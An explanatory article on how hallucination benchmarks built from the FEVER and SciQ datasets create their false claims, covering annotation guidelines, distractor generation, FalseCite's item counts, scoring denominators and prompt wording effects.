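# Hallucination tests built from FEVER and SciQ: how the false claims are made and what the scores can and cannot measure

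## What is a false-claim test of hallucination?

In artificial intelligence research, a hallucination is output from a language model that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and it can write a wrong date as fluently as a right one. In a false-claim test, a researcher gives the model a statement that a dataset treats as false, such as "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998", and records whether the model accepts it.

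Writing and checking thousands of false statements is slow, so some researchers take them from datasets that others built for other purposes. Two examples are FEVER, a collection of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia, and SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) combines the two into FalseCite, a set of about 82,000 false claims, and reports a "hallucination rate" for each model tested. Researchers define "hallucination" in several ways, and what the rate measures depends on the definition used.

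### Three senses of hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in automatic summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true. Later language models often answer without a source document, and the term came to cover factual errors too.

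The word "hallucination" is now used in three senses. A model may say something false about the world. It may contradict a text that the user supplied, as when a summary reports a rise in profits and the article reported a fall. Or it may state something for which its training gave it no basis. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of this third sense in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Those dates are also false claims about the world, so the senses overlap.

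They come apart in other cases, and Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, build their definitions on the difference. They distinguish hallucination from a failure of factuality by the reference against which one checks the output. Factuality is correctness against an established outside source. Hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to, and it takes two forms:

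- Extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the training data, which the input can neither support nor refute.
- Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input.

Bang and colleagues give examples about the Summer Olympics. In one, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 tells a user that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this answer is wrong, because Paris has since hosted the Games, but they do not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

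Other researchers use the same terms differently. *Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which translates FEVER and two related datasets into other languages, uses "intrinsic" only for responses that contradict themselves. It uses "extrinsic" for statements that conflict with established knowledge, which is close to what Bang and colleagues call a failure of factuality. Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident or plausible to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it that way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said that their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues would not count a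 response that begins "I am not sure but maybe" as a hallucination, even if the rest is wrong.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by making the assumptions behind each test explicit. Their definition uses a reference world W, which determines what is true, and a conflict policy P, which determines what prevails when sources disagree. For an input x and a model's response y, C(y) is the set of separate factual claims in the response. A function T labels each claim c in C(y) true, false or unknown, given W, P and x. The response hallucinates, relative to W and P, if and only if T labels at least one claim false. Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for P with a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts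 the source, while a question-answering researcher might not.

A false-claim test has the same difficulty, because the falsehood is in the prompt. Whether a model hallucinates by repeating "1998" or by correcting it depends on whether its answer is judged against the prompt or the facts. Mao and colleagues judge it against the facts, and describe their subject as factual error. The definitions in *HalluLens* fit this case badly. A repeated "1998" may well conflict with the training data, but it agrees with the input, and extrinsic hallucination covers only what the input neither supports nor refutes. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model contradicts the facts, and it detects invention only when the model adds false details of its own.

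### FEVER, SciQ and FalseCite

For *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and alter many of them, which produced 185,445 claims. Annotators then labelled each claim SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO according to the text of Wikipedia in June 2017. Thorne and colleagues wanted to develop automatic fact-checkers that search Wikipedia for evidence and then label the claim. For example, a program can refute "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" by finding the sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island. Their best system found the right evidence and gave the right label for 31.87% of claims. Tests of language models often drop the search and have the model answer from what it learned in training.

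SciQ is a set of 13,679 school-level science questions, described in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017). Welbl, Liu and Gardner paid online workers to write the questions from textbook passages, as material for programs that answer science exam questions. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, called distractors. For example, the correct answer to "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" is alpha decay, and the distractors are beta, gamma and zeta decay. SciQ contains wrong answers but no false statements, so anyone who wants false statements has to assemble them from the questions and distractors.

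Mao and colleagues did this with the template "the answer to [question] is [distractor]". The decay question yields three false claims, one of them that the answer is "gamma decay". They report making about 35,000 claims this way, which matches three for each of the 11,679 training questions listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "sciq"*. They also report taking FEVER's false-labelled claims, about 47,000, a figure that is harder to account for because the published portions of FEVER contain only 43,107 REFUTED claims. FalseCite has no true claims for comparison. It tests whether a made-up citation makes a model more likely to go along with a falsehood. The three models that Mao and colleagues tested, all well behind the frontier of 2026, went along with falsehoods more often when a citation was attached.

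### One claim through the five stages

To run a test, researchers choose claims, write prompts, collect and grade the responses, and compute a rate. The Backstreet Boys claim is one of the items FalseCite takes from FEVER, and the band in fact formed in 1993.

Choosing this claim affects the score because models do better on some subjects than on others. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the network of links, as a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on questions from the obscure pages. A set full of claims about famous pop groups would therefore tend to give a lower hallucination rate than a set about minor rivers.

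The researcher then chooses how to present the claim to the model. The plainest version of FalseCite gives the model only the sentence, with no question or instruction. Another version gives it "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." A researcher could also ask whether the sentence is true. Small differences like these affect the results. Zhang and colleagues found in early trials that long, detailed prompts led models to miss instructions, and that models performed worse when the prompt and the claim were in different languages.

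The researcher then has to decide how the software picks each word of the model's response. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word (or fragment of a word). The software can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random among the likely ones. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured the effect of this choice on a model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the software always took the most likely word after false prompts, 27.95% of the named entities in the text, such as people and places, were missing from the relevant Wikipedia page. With the same model and prompts, the figure was 40.49% when the software drew at random from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability.

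Suppose the response is "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 in Orlando, Florida." The grader, a person or another model, must decide whether this is a hallucination. The city is right but the year is wrong, and under Liu and colleagues' rule, one false claim makes the response a hallucination. Other responses are harder to classify. A model might write only that the band's first album came out in 1996, which is true and hard to reconcile with the prompt but doesn't correct it. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to mark each response as hallucinated, not hallucinated or unsure. GPT-4.1 had no internet access, so it judged the responses from memory.

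The last stage turns the marks into a percentage, and the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues report the hallucination rate among questions that a model did not refuse to answer. On their short factual questions, GPT-4o did slightly better, with a rate of 45.15% against 48.37% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. But the Llama model refused 83.09% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4.13%. Counted over all questions, the rates are about 8% for the Llama model and about 43% for GPT-4o. Both denominators are valid. The rate over answered questions measures how far to trust an answer once the model gives it, and the rate over all questions measures how often a question leads to a wrong answer.

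Some hallucination rates are calculated without counting hallucinations. *Knowledge Capsules* (2026), which presents a method for adding outside knowledge to a model, computes its hallucination rate on FEVER as 100 minus the percentage of correct labels, and calls the result an internal proxy. If a test set has both true and false claims, wrongly rejecting a true claim raises this rate as much as accepting a false one.

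### Four tasks for the model

The prompt also determines the model's task, which may be to judge a claim, choose an answer, respond to a claim or continue a text.

In tests that use FEVER, the model usually judges a claim. Zhang and colleagues' general prompt begins "Label the following claim with truthfulness into" and offers the words true and false. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), a public comparison of models, gives the model sixteen worked examples, has it predict whether a FEVER claim is supported or refuted, and reports the share of correct labels. Welbl and colleagues designed SciQ as a multiple-choice task in which the model picks one of four options. Both are verdict formats, which are easy to grade because the grader only compares a label or an option with the answer key. However, the model writes no statement of its own, and a wrong label differs from the fluent falsehood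 that people usually mean by hallucination.

In free-response formats, the model writes its own text. FalseCite, for example, gives the model a claim and lets it respond in any way. Lee and colleagues instead had models continue a text. One of their false openings is "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", which the 530-billion-parameter model continued by recommending too much red meat, then sugar, then fat. Lee and colleagues checked continuations using FEVER's record of which Wikipedia page is relevant to each claim.

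A sentence like "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998", given on its own, could be a remark to respond to or a text to continue, and how a model treats it depends largely on its training. A model trained for conversation will often treat it as a remark from a user and may correct it. A model trained only to predict text is more likely to treat it as the start of an article and write a next sentence that matches. The grader may mark that next sentence as a hallucination, although the prompt included no instruction to check the date.

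## How were the false statements in FEVER and SciQ written?

People wrote most of the false material in both datasets, with some help from a program for SciQ. What counts as "false" in each dataset depends largely on the instructions the writers received.

### From a Wikipedia sentence to a claim

Thorne and colleagues worked from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They took 5,000 pages from a list of the most visited, added the pages these linked to, and drew sentences from the opening sections of the resulting 50,000 or so pages. FEVER's claims are therefore mostly about well-known people, places and works.

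The team had 50 annotators, all native speakers of US English, and half of them worked only on writing claims. An annotator saw a randomly chosen sentence from a Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The claims had to name the subject instead of using a pronoun, and they could not contain hedges such as "might be". Under the guidelines, annotators had to use the Wikipedia text even though some of it might be inaccurate, because checking it was not their job.

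Thorne and colleagues gave annotators a "dictionary", a list of the terms linked in the source sentence, each with the first sentence of its own Wikipedia page. Claims that only restated the source sentence would have been too easy to verify, but if annotators could have used anything they knew, their claims would have been hard to check against Wikipedia alone. For example, a sentence about India's neighbours came with the opening sentence of the page on China, which described China as the world's most populous country. An annotator combined the two to write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country. A fact-checker needs both pages to verify that claim.

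### Six ways to alter a claim

Annotators then altered the claims. Thorne and colleagues call the altered versions mutations and specified six types. Their guidelines illustrate all six with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Type of mutation | Example | Relation to the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Same meaning |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | Contradicts it |
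| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Names another country |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Names an event instead of a country |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Implies it |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Follows from it, as the UK was then in the EU |

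If the original claim is true, only its negation must be false. A true claim stays true when it is rephrased or made more general. Substituting or adding a detail can produce either a true or a false claim. Both substitutions here are true, because Obama has been to France and to the dinner.

An altered claim is therefore not necessarily false. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021) pairs FEVER claims with the unaltered facts from which annotators made them, as material for programs that correct errors. In the 79,970 training pairs, about 47% of the claims are labelled SUPPORTED, 27% NOT ENOUGH INFO and 25% REFUTED. Anyone who wants false claims from FEVER has to select them by label.

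Annotators were to spend up to about a minute on each altered claim. They could use their own knowledge here, as long as someone could check the result against public information. They found negation difficult, and in trials most of them did little more than add "not". To discourage this, Thorne and colleagues added more examples and made the interface highlight any altered claim containing "not". The pattern persisted. *HoVer* (2020), a later set of claims that require evidence from several articles, takes steps against it because most claims with a negation word are REFUTED.

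Claims made this way may also differ from the mistakes that people and programs make in ordinary writing. Thorne and Vlachos warn that FEVER's mutations may not represent the range of factual errors in real documents. FEVER's claims average 9.4 words (counting punctuation marks as words) and cover one fact each, so an error is usually a single changed detail in a plain sentence. The dataset has no counterpart to an article that makes a wrong argument or presents true facts in a misleading order.

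### Labelling claims against Wikipedia

Labelling was a separate task, in which the annotator knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. The screen showed the opening sections of that page and the pages it linked to, and the annotator could add any other Wikipedia page by its address. An annotator who chose SUPPORTED or REFUTED also had to record the sentences that justified the label. NOT ENOUGH INFO was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

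Annotators could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the subject. They had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave stronger reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. "Schindler's List received no awards" is REFUTED because the film won seven Academy Awards, according to its page. A claim is also REFUTED if it gives the wrong value for something that can have only one. In the guidelines' example, the claim is that David Schwimmer finished acting in *Friends* in 2005, but the series ended in 2004, according to the page.

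Many false claims are harder to refute than these because Wikipedia rarely states what is not the case. The guidelines do not let an annotator refute a claim that someone was a lawyer just because the page calls them an actor, since the person may have been both. An annotator also cannot refute a claim that someone appeared in a film just because the film is missing from a list. The page must show that the person was born after the film's release or had their first role well after it.

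The rule is so strict that Thorne and colleagues wanted the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, even though most readers would call it false. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships. REFUTED required more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that she was denied Canadian citizenship. An annotator who happened to know that she was not a Canadian citizen was supposed to ignore that knowledge.

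So NOT ENOUGH INFO contains some false claims and some true ones that are missing from Wikipedia. A researcher who treats the whole category as false will include true claims by mistake. Using only REFUTED claims avoids this, but limits the researcher to false claims that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicts.

Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the words TRUE and FALSE, explaining that they chose Wikipedia as their source but do not consider it the only source worth consulting. Their labels describe how a claim relates to a text, and the text can be wrong, inconsistent or out of date. They found, for example, that one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd. The claim about India's border was correct in 2017 and still agrees with Wikipedia's text from June of that year, but India no longer borders the world's most populous country because, by United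 Nations estimates, it overtook China in population in 2023.

### FEVER's size and quality checks

Thorne and colleagues divided the claims into four sets and put all the claims from any one Wikipedia page in the same set. This keeps pages used in training out of the test.

| Portion | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
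| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |
| Total | 93,367 | 43,107 | 48,971 | 185,445 |

The smaller portions have equal numbers of each label because the researchers discarded surplus claims at random. In the training portion, only about one claim in five is REFUTED. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition for fact-checking programs. The organisers merged the development and test portions and scored entries on the reserved portion, whose labels they did not publish. That left 36,441 REFUTED claims with public labels.

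Annotators also checked the writing of the claims while labelling them. They skipped 1.01% of the claims, found typing errors in 2.11%, and flagged 6.63% as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered." The researchers excluded the flagged claims.

To measure how far the labels depended on who gave them, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims. They report a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841. Fleiss kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

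κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave the same claim the same label. Pₑ is the proportion that would agree if annotators ignored the claims and chose labels at random, using each label as often as it occurs overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If the annotators used the three labels in the proportions given by the table's overall totals, two of them would agree by chance about 38% of the time, and a kappa of 0.6841 would mean that they agreed roughly 80% of the time. Thorne and colleagues call the result encouraging for such a complex task. They compare it with a kappa of 0.7 on an earlier dataset whose annotators were given the evidence and did not have to look for it. Still, on this estimate two annotators would disagree on about one claim in five, and most claims had only one annotator.

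Expert annotators also checked the evidence for 1% of the data by searching the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that bore on a claim. Measured against their results, 95.42% of the evidence that ordinary annotators had selected was right, but they had found only 72.36% of the relevant evidence. A missed sentence affects the label only when the annotator has found no other evidence that settles the claim, because the annotator will then choose NOT ENOUGH INFO. Thorne and colleagues report that when volunteers re-examined 618 claims after the competition, 87 NOT ENOUGH INFO labels needed changing but only three of the others did. Errors of this kind mostly mean that some false claims are missing from the REFUTED set.

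Finally, Thorne and colleagues examined 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% of them correct in both label and evidence. Most of the faulty examples had the right label but insufficient evidence. Only 4 of the 227 (1.8%) had the wrong label. With so few examples, the rate in the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.5%, and they do not give a separate figure for REFUTED claims. They also judged the labels by their own guidelines, under which NOT ENOUGH INFO is the correct label for "Shakira is Canadian". The 1.8% therefore measures mistakes in applying those guidelines and cannot show how often a label differs from the truth.

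### From a textbook passage to a question

For SciQ, Welbl and colleagues needed science text that was accurate and not too specialised. They chose 28 study books in biology, chemistry, earth science and physics, from elementary school to introductory college level. Many came from CK-12 and OpenStax, which publish free textbooks. Web searches had returned too many commercial and irrelevant pages. Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English, had offered facts that were too narrow for a school exam, such as the length and weight of a bird called the hoatzin.

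A program then looked for paragraphs with enough simple declarative sentences. For instance, it rejected sentences that were very short or long, mentioned a graph, or used absolute words such as "never".

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For 30 cents, a worker chose one of three paragraphs and wrote a question that it answered. In 12.1% of cases the worker rejected all three. Questions had to be about general principles, and answers could be no longer than three words. The instructions also ruled out ambiguous questions, which matters because when a question has several right answers, it is easy to write a "wrong" answer that is correct.

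### Where the distractors came from

The question and its correct answer then went to another worker, who supplied the three distractors for 20 cents. Welbl and colleagues had found that coming up with reasonable distractors took the most time when they wrote questions themselves, so they built a program to suggest some. It ranked 488,819 words and phrases for each question and showed the worker the top six.

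The program was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into one score. Each tree tests a candidate for a series of features, such as whether it is plural, and then estimates how likely it is to be a good distractor. Welbl and colleagues trained 500 trees on 3,705 real fourth- and eighth-grade exam questions, holding back a fifth for validation. They used the wrong options in those questions as examples of good distractors and randomly chosen expressions as examples of bad ones.

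The trees could draw on several kinds of information about the question, the correct answer and the candidate:

- The meanings of the words, in the form of lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts.
- Grammar and form, including part of speech, singular or plural, length, spelling, word endings, and the presence of numbers or units.
- Category, taken mainly from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. If the answer is "heart", for example, "liver" is a promising distractor because both are organs.

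On the held-back questions, the program distinguished real distractors from random expressions with 94.2% accuracy. This is a fairly easy task, and the distractors the program suggested were uneven in quality. For a question about which element's atoms are found in amines, a class of compounds, the answer is nitrogen. The program suggested four other elements (oxygen, hydrogen, calcium and silicon), but also "nutrient" and "soil".

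No feature tests whether a candidate is a wrong answer, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants false statements. The program learned what wrong options in exams look like, and they look much like right ones. A second correct answer would often have the same part of speech and category as the first, so it would tend to score well, and the worker had to notice that it was correct.

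The worker could take at most two of the six suggestions and had to write at least one distractor. Welbl and colleagues added this requirement after finding in a pilot that it made workers engage more with the task and produce better distractors. Under this rule, the program could have supplied up to two thirds of the distractors in the finished dataset. It supplied 36.1%, or roughly 14,800 of 41,037, and workers wrote the rest.

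Welbl and colleagues set aside 1,000 of SciQ's questions for validation and another 1,000 for testing. The whole project employed 175 workers and cost up to $10,415.

### Did anyone check that the distractors were false?

Welbl and colleagues describe no separate check that all three distractors in a finished SciQ question were wrong. The worker who supplied the distractors also reviewed the question and could reject it as ungrammatical, unrelated to science, too specialised or wrongly answered. Workers passed 92.8% of the questions, but they reviewed only the question and the answer marked as correct, and they did so before the set of distractors was complete.

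Two later tests of the finished questions give only indirect evidence. In one, people saw a SciQ question beside a real exam question and tried to pick the real one. They chose correctly in 55 of 100 pairs, which is not reliably better than guessing. This suggests that SciQ questions resemble exam questions, but it doesn't show that each has only one right answer.

In the other, 13 people with access to the web answered 50 questions each and chose the marked answer 87.8% of the time, missing about 79 of the 650 questions. Some of these misses must be ordinary mistakes, but in some a distractor may also have been correct or the marked answer may have been wrong. Welbl and colleagues do not separate these cases from ordinary mistakes. The misses also would not reveal every faulty distractor, since a person who sees two correct options may still pick the marked one.

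A more thorough check would use methods from educational testing. *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) calls expert review and large-scale psychometric testing the most robust way to evaluate distractors. In such testing, many people take the test and researchers analyse which options they choose. If the strongest students often choose the same "wrong" option, that option may be correct. SciQ's 650 answers cover less than 5% of the questions, which is far too few for this analysis.

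Sun and Wang (2024) later examined SciQ's one-word distractors while designing a program that writes distractors for fill-in-the-blank questions. In *Constructing Cloze Questions Generatively*, they report that about 94% of these distractors belong to the same broad WordNet category as the correct answer. Absurd distractors are therefore probably uncommon, at least among the one-word ones. The analysis does not show that the distractors are false, since a word in the same category as the correct answer could also be correct.

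### What "false" means in each dataset

In FEVER, an annotator labeled a claim REFUTED after deciding that it conflicts with Wikipedia, and recorded the sentences that show the conflict. Another person can look up those sentences and disagree. In SciQ, a worker chose or wrote each distractor as a wrong answer but didn't record why it was wrong. The textbook passage usually supports the correct answer and often doesn't mention the distractors, so the reason for calling them false is that the question has only one correct answer.

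That reasoning is sound only if the question has exactly one correct answer. One SciQ question asks what type of organism is commonly used to make foods such as cheese and yogurt. The marked answer is "mesophilic organisms", which grow best at moderate temperatures, and the distractors are protozoa, gymnosperms and viruses, all of which are wrong. But a worker could easily have listed "bacteria" alongside protozoa and viruses. That distractor would have been correct, and no later step was designed to catch it. FEVER's annotators could label a doubtful claim NOT ENOUGH INFO, but SciQ has no such category for a doubtful distractor.

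Even when a question has one marked answer, a distractor may be false only under an assumption that the question leaves out. One question asks for the least dangerous type of radioactive decay, and its passage gives alpha decay as the answer. That is right for a source outside the body, because skin stops alpha particles. If someone swallows or inhales the source, alpha particles do more damage than gamma rays, and "gamma decay" becomes the better answer of the two, so a model's choice to accept it may be defensible. Another distractor, "zeta decay", is always wrong because there is no such type of decay, and a model that accepts it has accepted a made-up term.

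SciQ is less likely to go out of date than FEVER, because school science changes slowly, while many of FEVER's claims are about living people, current records and unfinished careers. FEVER's REFUTED claims are better documented than SciQ's false statements, but the documents date from June 2017.

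## How are claims chosen and reworded for a hallucination test?

For FalseCite, Mao and colleagues selected FEVER claims by label alone and left the annotators' wording unchanged. They put every SciQ distractor into the same template. They don't describe any review of the finished claims.

Claims selected by label vary widely in difficulty. The FalseCite claim "Darth Vader was created by a Canadian filmmaker" gets one detail wrong, since George Lucas is American. Almost nobody would believe others, such as "Barack Obama was the Miss Teen USA winner in 1997" and "Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team". Mao and colleagues wanted plausible falsehoods, but a REFUTED label shows only that Wikipedia contradicts the claim. To get plausible claims, they would have needed people or a model to rate each one. The mix of subtle and absurd claims probably affects the acceptance rate (the share of false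 claims that a model repeats or defends as true). In FalseCite, that mix depends on what FEVER's annotators happened to write.

### Do the item counts add up?

The reported SciQ count is consistent with using only the training questions, which would give exactly 35,037 claims. The FEVER count is harder to explain. Mao and colleagues report about 47,000 claims, but only 36,441 REFUTED claims have public labels.

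Adding the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims to the REFUTED ones would make the figure far too high, because FEVER's training portion alone has 65,414 claims with one of those two labels.

The most likely explanation is that FalseCite repeats many claims. Some widely used copies of FEVER have a row for each piece of evidence. In the copy that comes with TensorFlow, a machine learning software library, each row holds a claim, its label and the location of one evidence sentence, so a claim with three evidence sentences can fill three rows. The training portion has 311,431 rows for 145,449 claims, an average of 2.14 rows per claim. A dataset card on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, gives the same count, and another copy there has 263,822 training rows.

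Selecting the REFUTED rows from such a copy without removing repeats gives too high a count. The 29,775 REFUTED claims in the training portion would need an average of 1.58 rows each to reach 47,000. A copy with 228,277 training rows would average 1.57 rows per claim, so at that rate its REFUTED claims would fill about 46,700 rows. Repeated rows could therefore explain the 47,000 figure, but this is an inference, because Mao and colleagues do not name the copy they used, and REFUTED claims may have more or fewer rows than the average claim.

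If the inference is right, the FEVER part has about 30,000 distinct claims. Claims for which annotators recorded more evidence sentences would also be counted more times, giving them more influence on the score. A researcher can correct this by keeping only one row for each FEVER claim identification number.

### What the selection leaves out

Leaving out NOT ENOUGH INFO claims makes sense if every item has to be false, but it also removes many of the claims that a model is most likely to have no basis for answering. Wikipedia contradicts every REFUTED claim, and most language models train on Wikipedia. FalseCite therefore has few items for which the best response is "I don't know", and it is poorly suited to testing whether a model makes things up when its training data contained nothing relevant.

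FalseCite also contains no true claims, so a model that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. Mao and colleagues could have added true claims with little extra work. FEVER's training portion has 80,035 SUPPORTED claims, and putting SciQ's correct answers into the template used for the false claims would have produced 11,679 matching true ones.

### Three distractors and two subjects in one score

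The 35,037 SciQ claims test fewer than 35,037 separate pieces of knowledge, because several claims can come from the same question. One FalseCite item is based on the question "What is water falling from the sky called?" and the distractor "erosion". A model that knows the answer is precipitation can reject "erosion" and the question's two other distractors for the same reason, while a model that doesn't know may accept more than one of them. A faulty question can produce up to three faulty claims.

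Statisticians adjust for such overlap by estimating how many independent items would give an equally precise result:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of claims and m is the number of claims per question. The correlation ρ measures how similar a model's results are on claims from the same question, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For SciQ, n is 35,037 and m is 3. The claims are equivalent to about 17,500 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and to 11,679, the number of questions, if ρ is 1.

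At this scale the loss of precision is small. For an acceptance rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.8 in the worst case. The loss matters more when a researcher tests only a few hundred claims or compares narrow topics, such as genetics and optics. Using one randomly chosen distractor per question avoids the problem, but using all three can show which wrong answers a model accepts most often. An analysis that uses all three should group the claims by question.

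Combining two datasets in one score makes the score depend on how many claims each dataset supplies. Mao and colleagues wanted a range of subjects and styles, and FEVER's popular culture, politics and history complement SciQ's science. They report one combined rate for each model and type of citation. By their counts, FEVER supplies 57% of the claims. If repeated rows explain the 47,000, removing the repeats would lower FEVER's share to 46%. Suppose a model accepts 20% of the FEVER claims and 40% of the SciQ claims. With no change in the model's behaviour, its combined rate would be 28.5% with FEVER at 57% of the claims and 30.8% with FEVER at 46%.

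Separate rates for the two datasets would solve this but would not isolate the effect of subject matter, because FEVER's claims are ordinary sentences while every SciQ claim follows the template. If a model did worse on the SciQ claims, the cause could be the science or the template's odd wording.

### Three wordings of one SciQ item

A researcher can present the same wrong answer in several ways:

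| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| FalseCite's template | the answer to "What is water falling from the sky called?" is "erosion" |
| Declarative sentence | Water falling from the sky is called erosion. |
| Question with a false premise | Why is water falling from the sky called erosion? |

The template resembles a quiz answer that needs marking. It includes the original question, so the model can work out its own answer and compare it with the one given. For this item, GPT-4o-mini called "erosion" incorrect and gave "precipitation" as the right term. The declarative sentence makes the same claim in the style of FEVER, with no sign that it came from a quiz.

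The third version is a "why" question that presupposes the false claim, meaning that it treats the claim as already established. A model that answers the question directly has to accept the false premise, and to correct it, the model has to set aside what the user asked. An acceptance rate measured with one of these wordings may therefore not hold for the others. FalseCite uses only the template for SciQ, so its results cannot show how large the difference is.

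Some tests give the model evidence along with the claim. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) presents a method for checking reports written by groups of AI agents and tries it on FEVER claims accompanied by the relevant Wikipedia text. The task is then to compare a claim with a text, so a mistake is closer to intrinsic hallucination than to a gap in what the model learned.

### Turning questions into statements

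People can easily rewrite a question and its answer as a natural sentence, but automating this is difficult. Much of the work on it comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a given text. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) tried online workers, a neural network and a program with fixed grammatical rules.

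The rule-based program analyses the grammar of the question and rearranges the question and answer into a statement. Given "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and the answer "Trader Joe's", it must determine that "where" belongs with "go", not "buy", and then choose a preposition. Many of its difficulties involved prepositions and articles. For example, it produced the statement that Madonna "was born in August 16, 1958".

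Some workers corrected the program's drafts and others wrote statements from scratch. In samples of 100, 97% of the corrected drafts were grammatical and complete, compared with 91% of the statements written from scratch. Neither group saw the passage behind the question, because Demszky and colleagues did not want them to add facts from it.

They then trained the neural network, mostly on the workers' statements. Its output matched a human version word for word in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures understate its quality, since a question and answer can usually make more than one good sentence. But some of its rewording changed the facts. Given a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, the network wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall". In a false-claim test, this kind of mistake would add a second error to the statement, and a model might correct one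 error and repeat the other.

Demszky and colleagues also tested statements made from wrong answers, using MovieQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about film plots. They made 1,000 statements from correct options and 1,000 from wrong ones, choosing one wrong option at random for each question. Workers read the relevant part of the plot summary and rated how likely each statement was to be true. They judged about 80% of the statements from wrong options unlikely to be true and the remaining fifth or so likely. Film plots leave more room for interpretation than school science, so this figure doesn't apply to SciQ. In SciQ too, though, the passage doesn't support a statement made from a wrong option, but may not contradict it either.

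In *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022) applied this kind of conversion to SciQ and 15 other datasets. They trained a small network on Demszky and colleagues' examples, but it struggled with long or complex questions and often left the answer out of the statement. Larger networks had the same problem. Forcing the network to include the answer often produced ungrammatical or meaningless sentences. They instead had a program add the answer to the end of any statement that contained less than half of it, and accepted that some statements would be repetitive.

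They were using the statements to help a program choose the correct answer, so they preferred a repetitive statement to one that left out the answer. A missing answer would be more serious in a false-claim test. Without "erosion", the example above could become "Water falls from the sky", which is true and doesn't belong in a list of false claims.

A researcher could also collect true statements by mistake from the SciTail dataset. In *SCITAIL*, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark made statements from science exam questions, and Demszky and colleagues report that human experts did the rewriting. According to the description on Hugging Face, each statement uses the correct answer, and a label records whether a sentence from the web supports it. Of the 27,026 examples, 16,925 are labelled "neutral", which means that the web sentence does not support the statement, though the statement may still be true.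 A researcher who used the neutral examples as false claims would fill the test with true statements.

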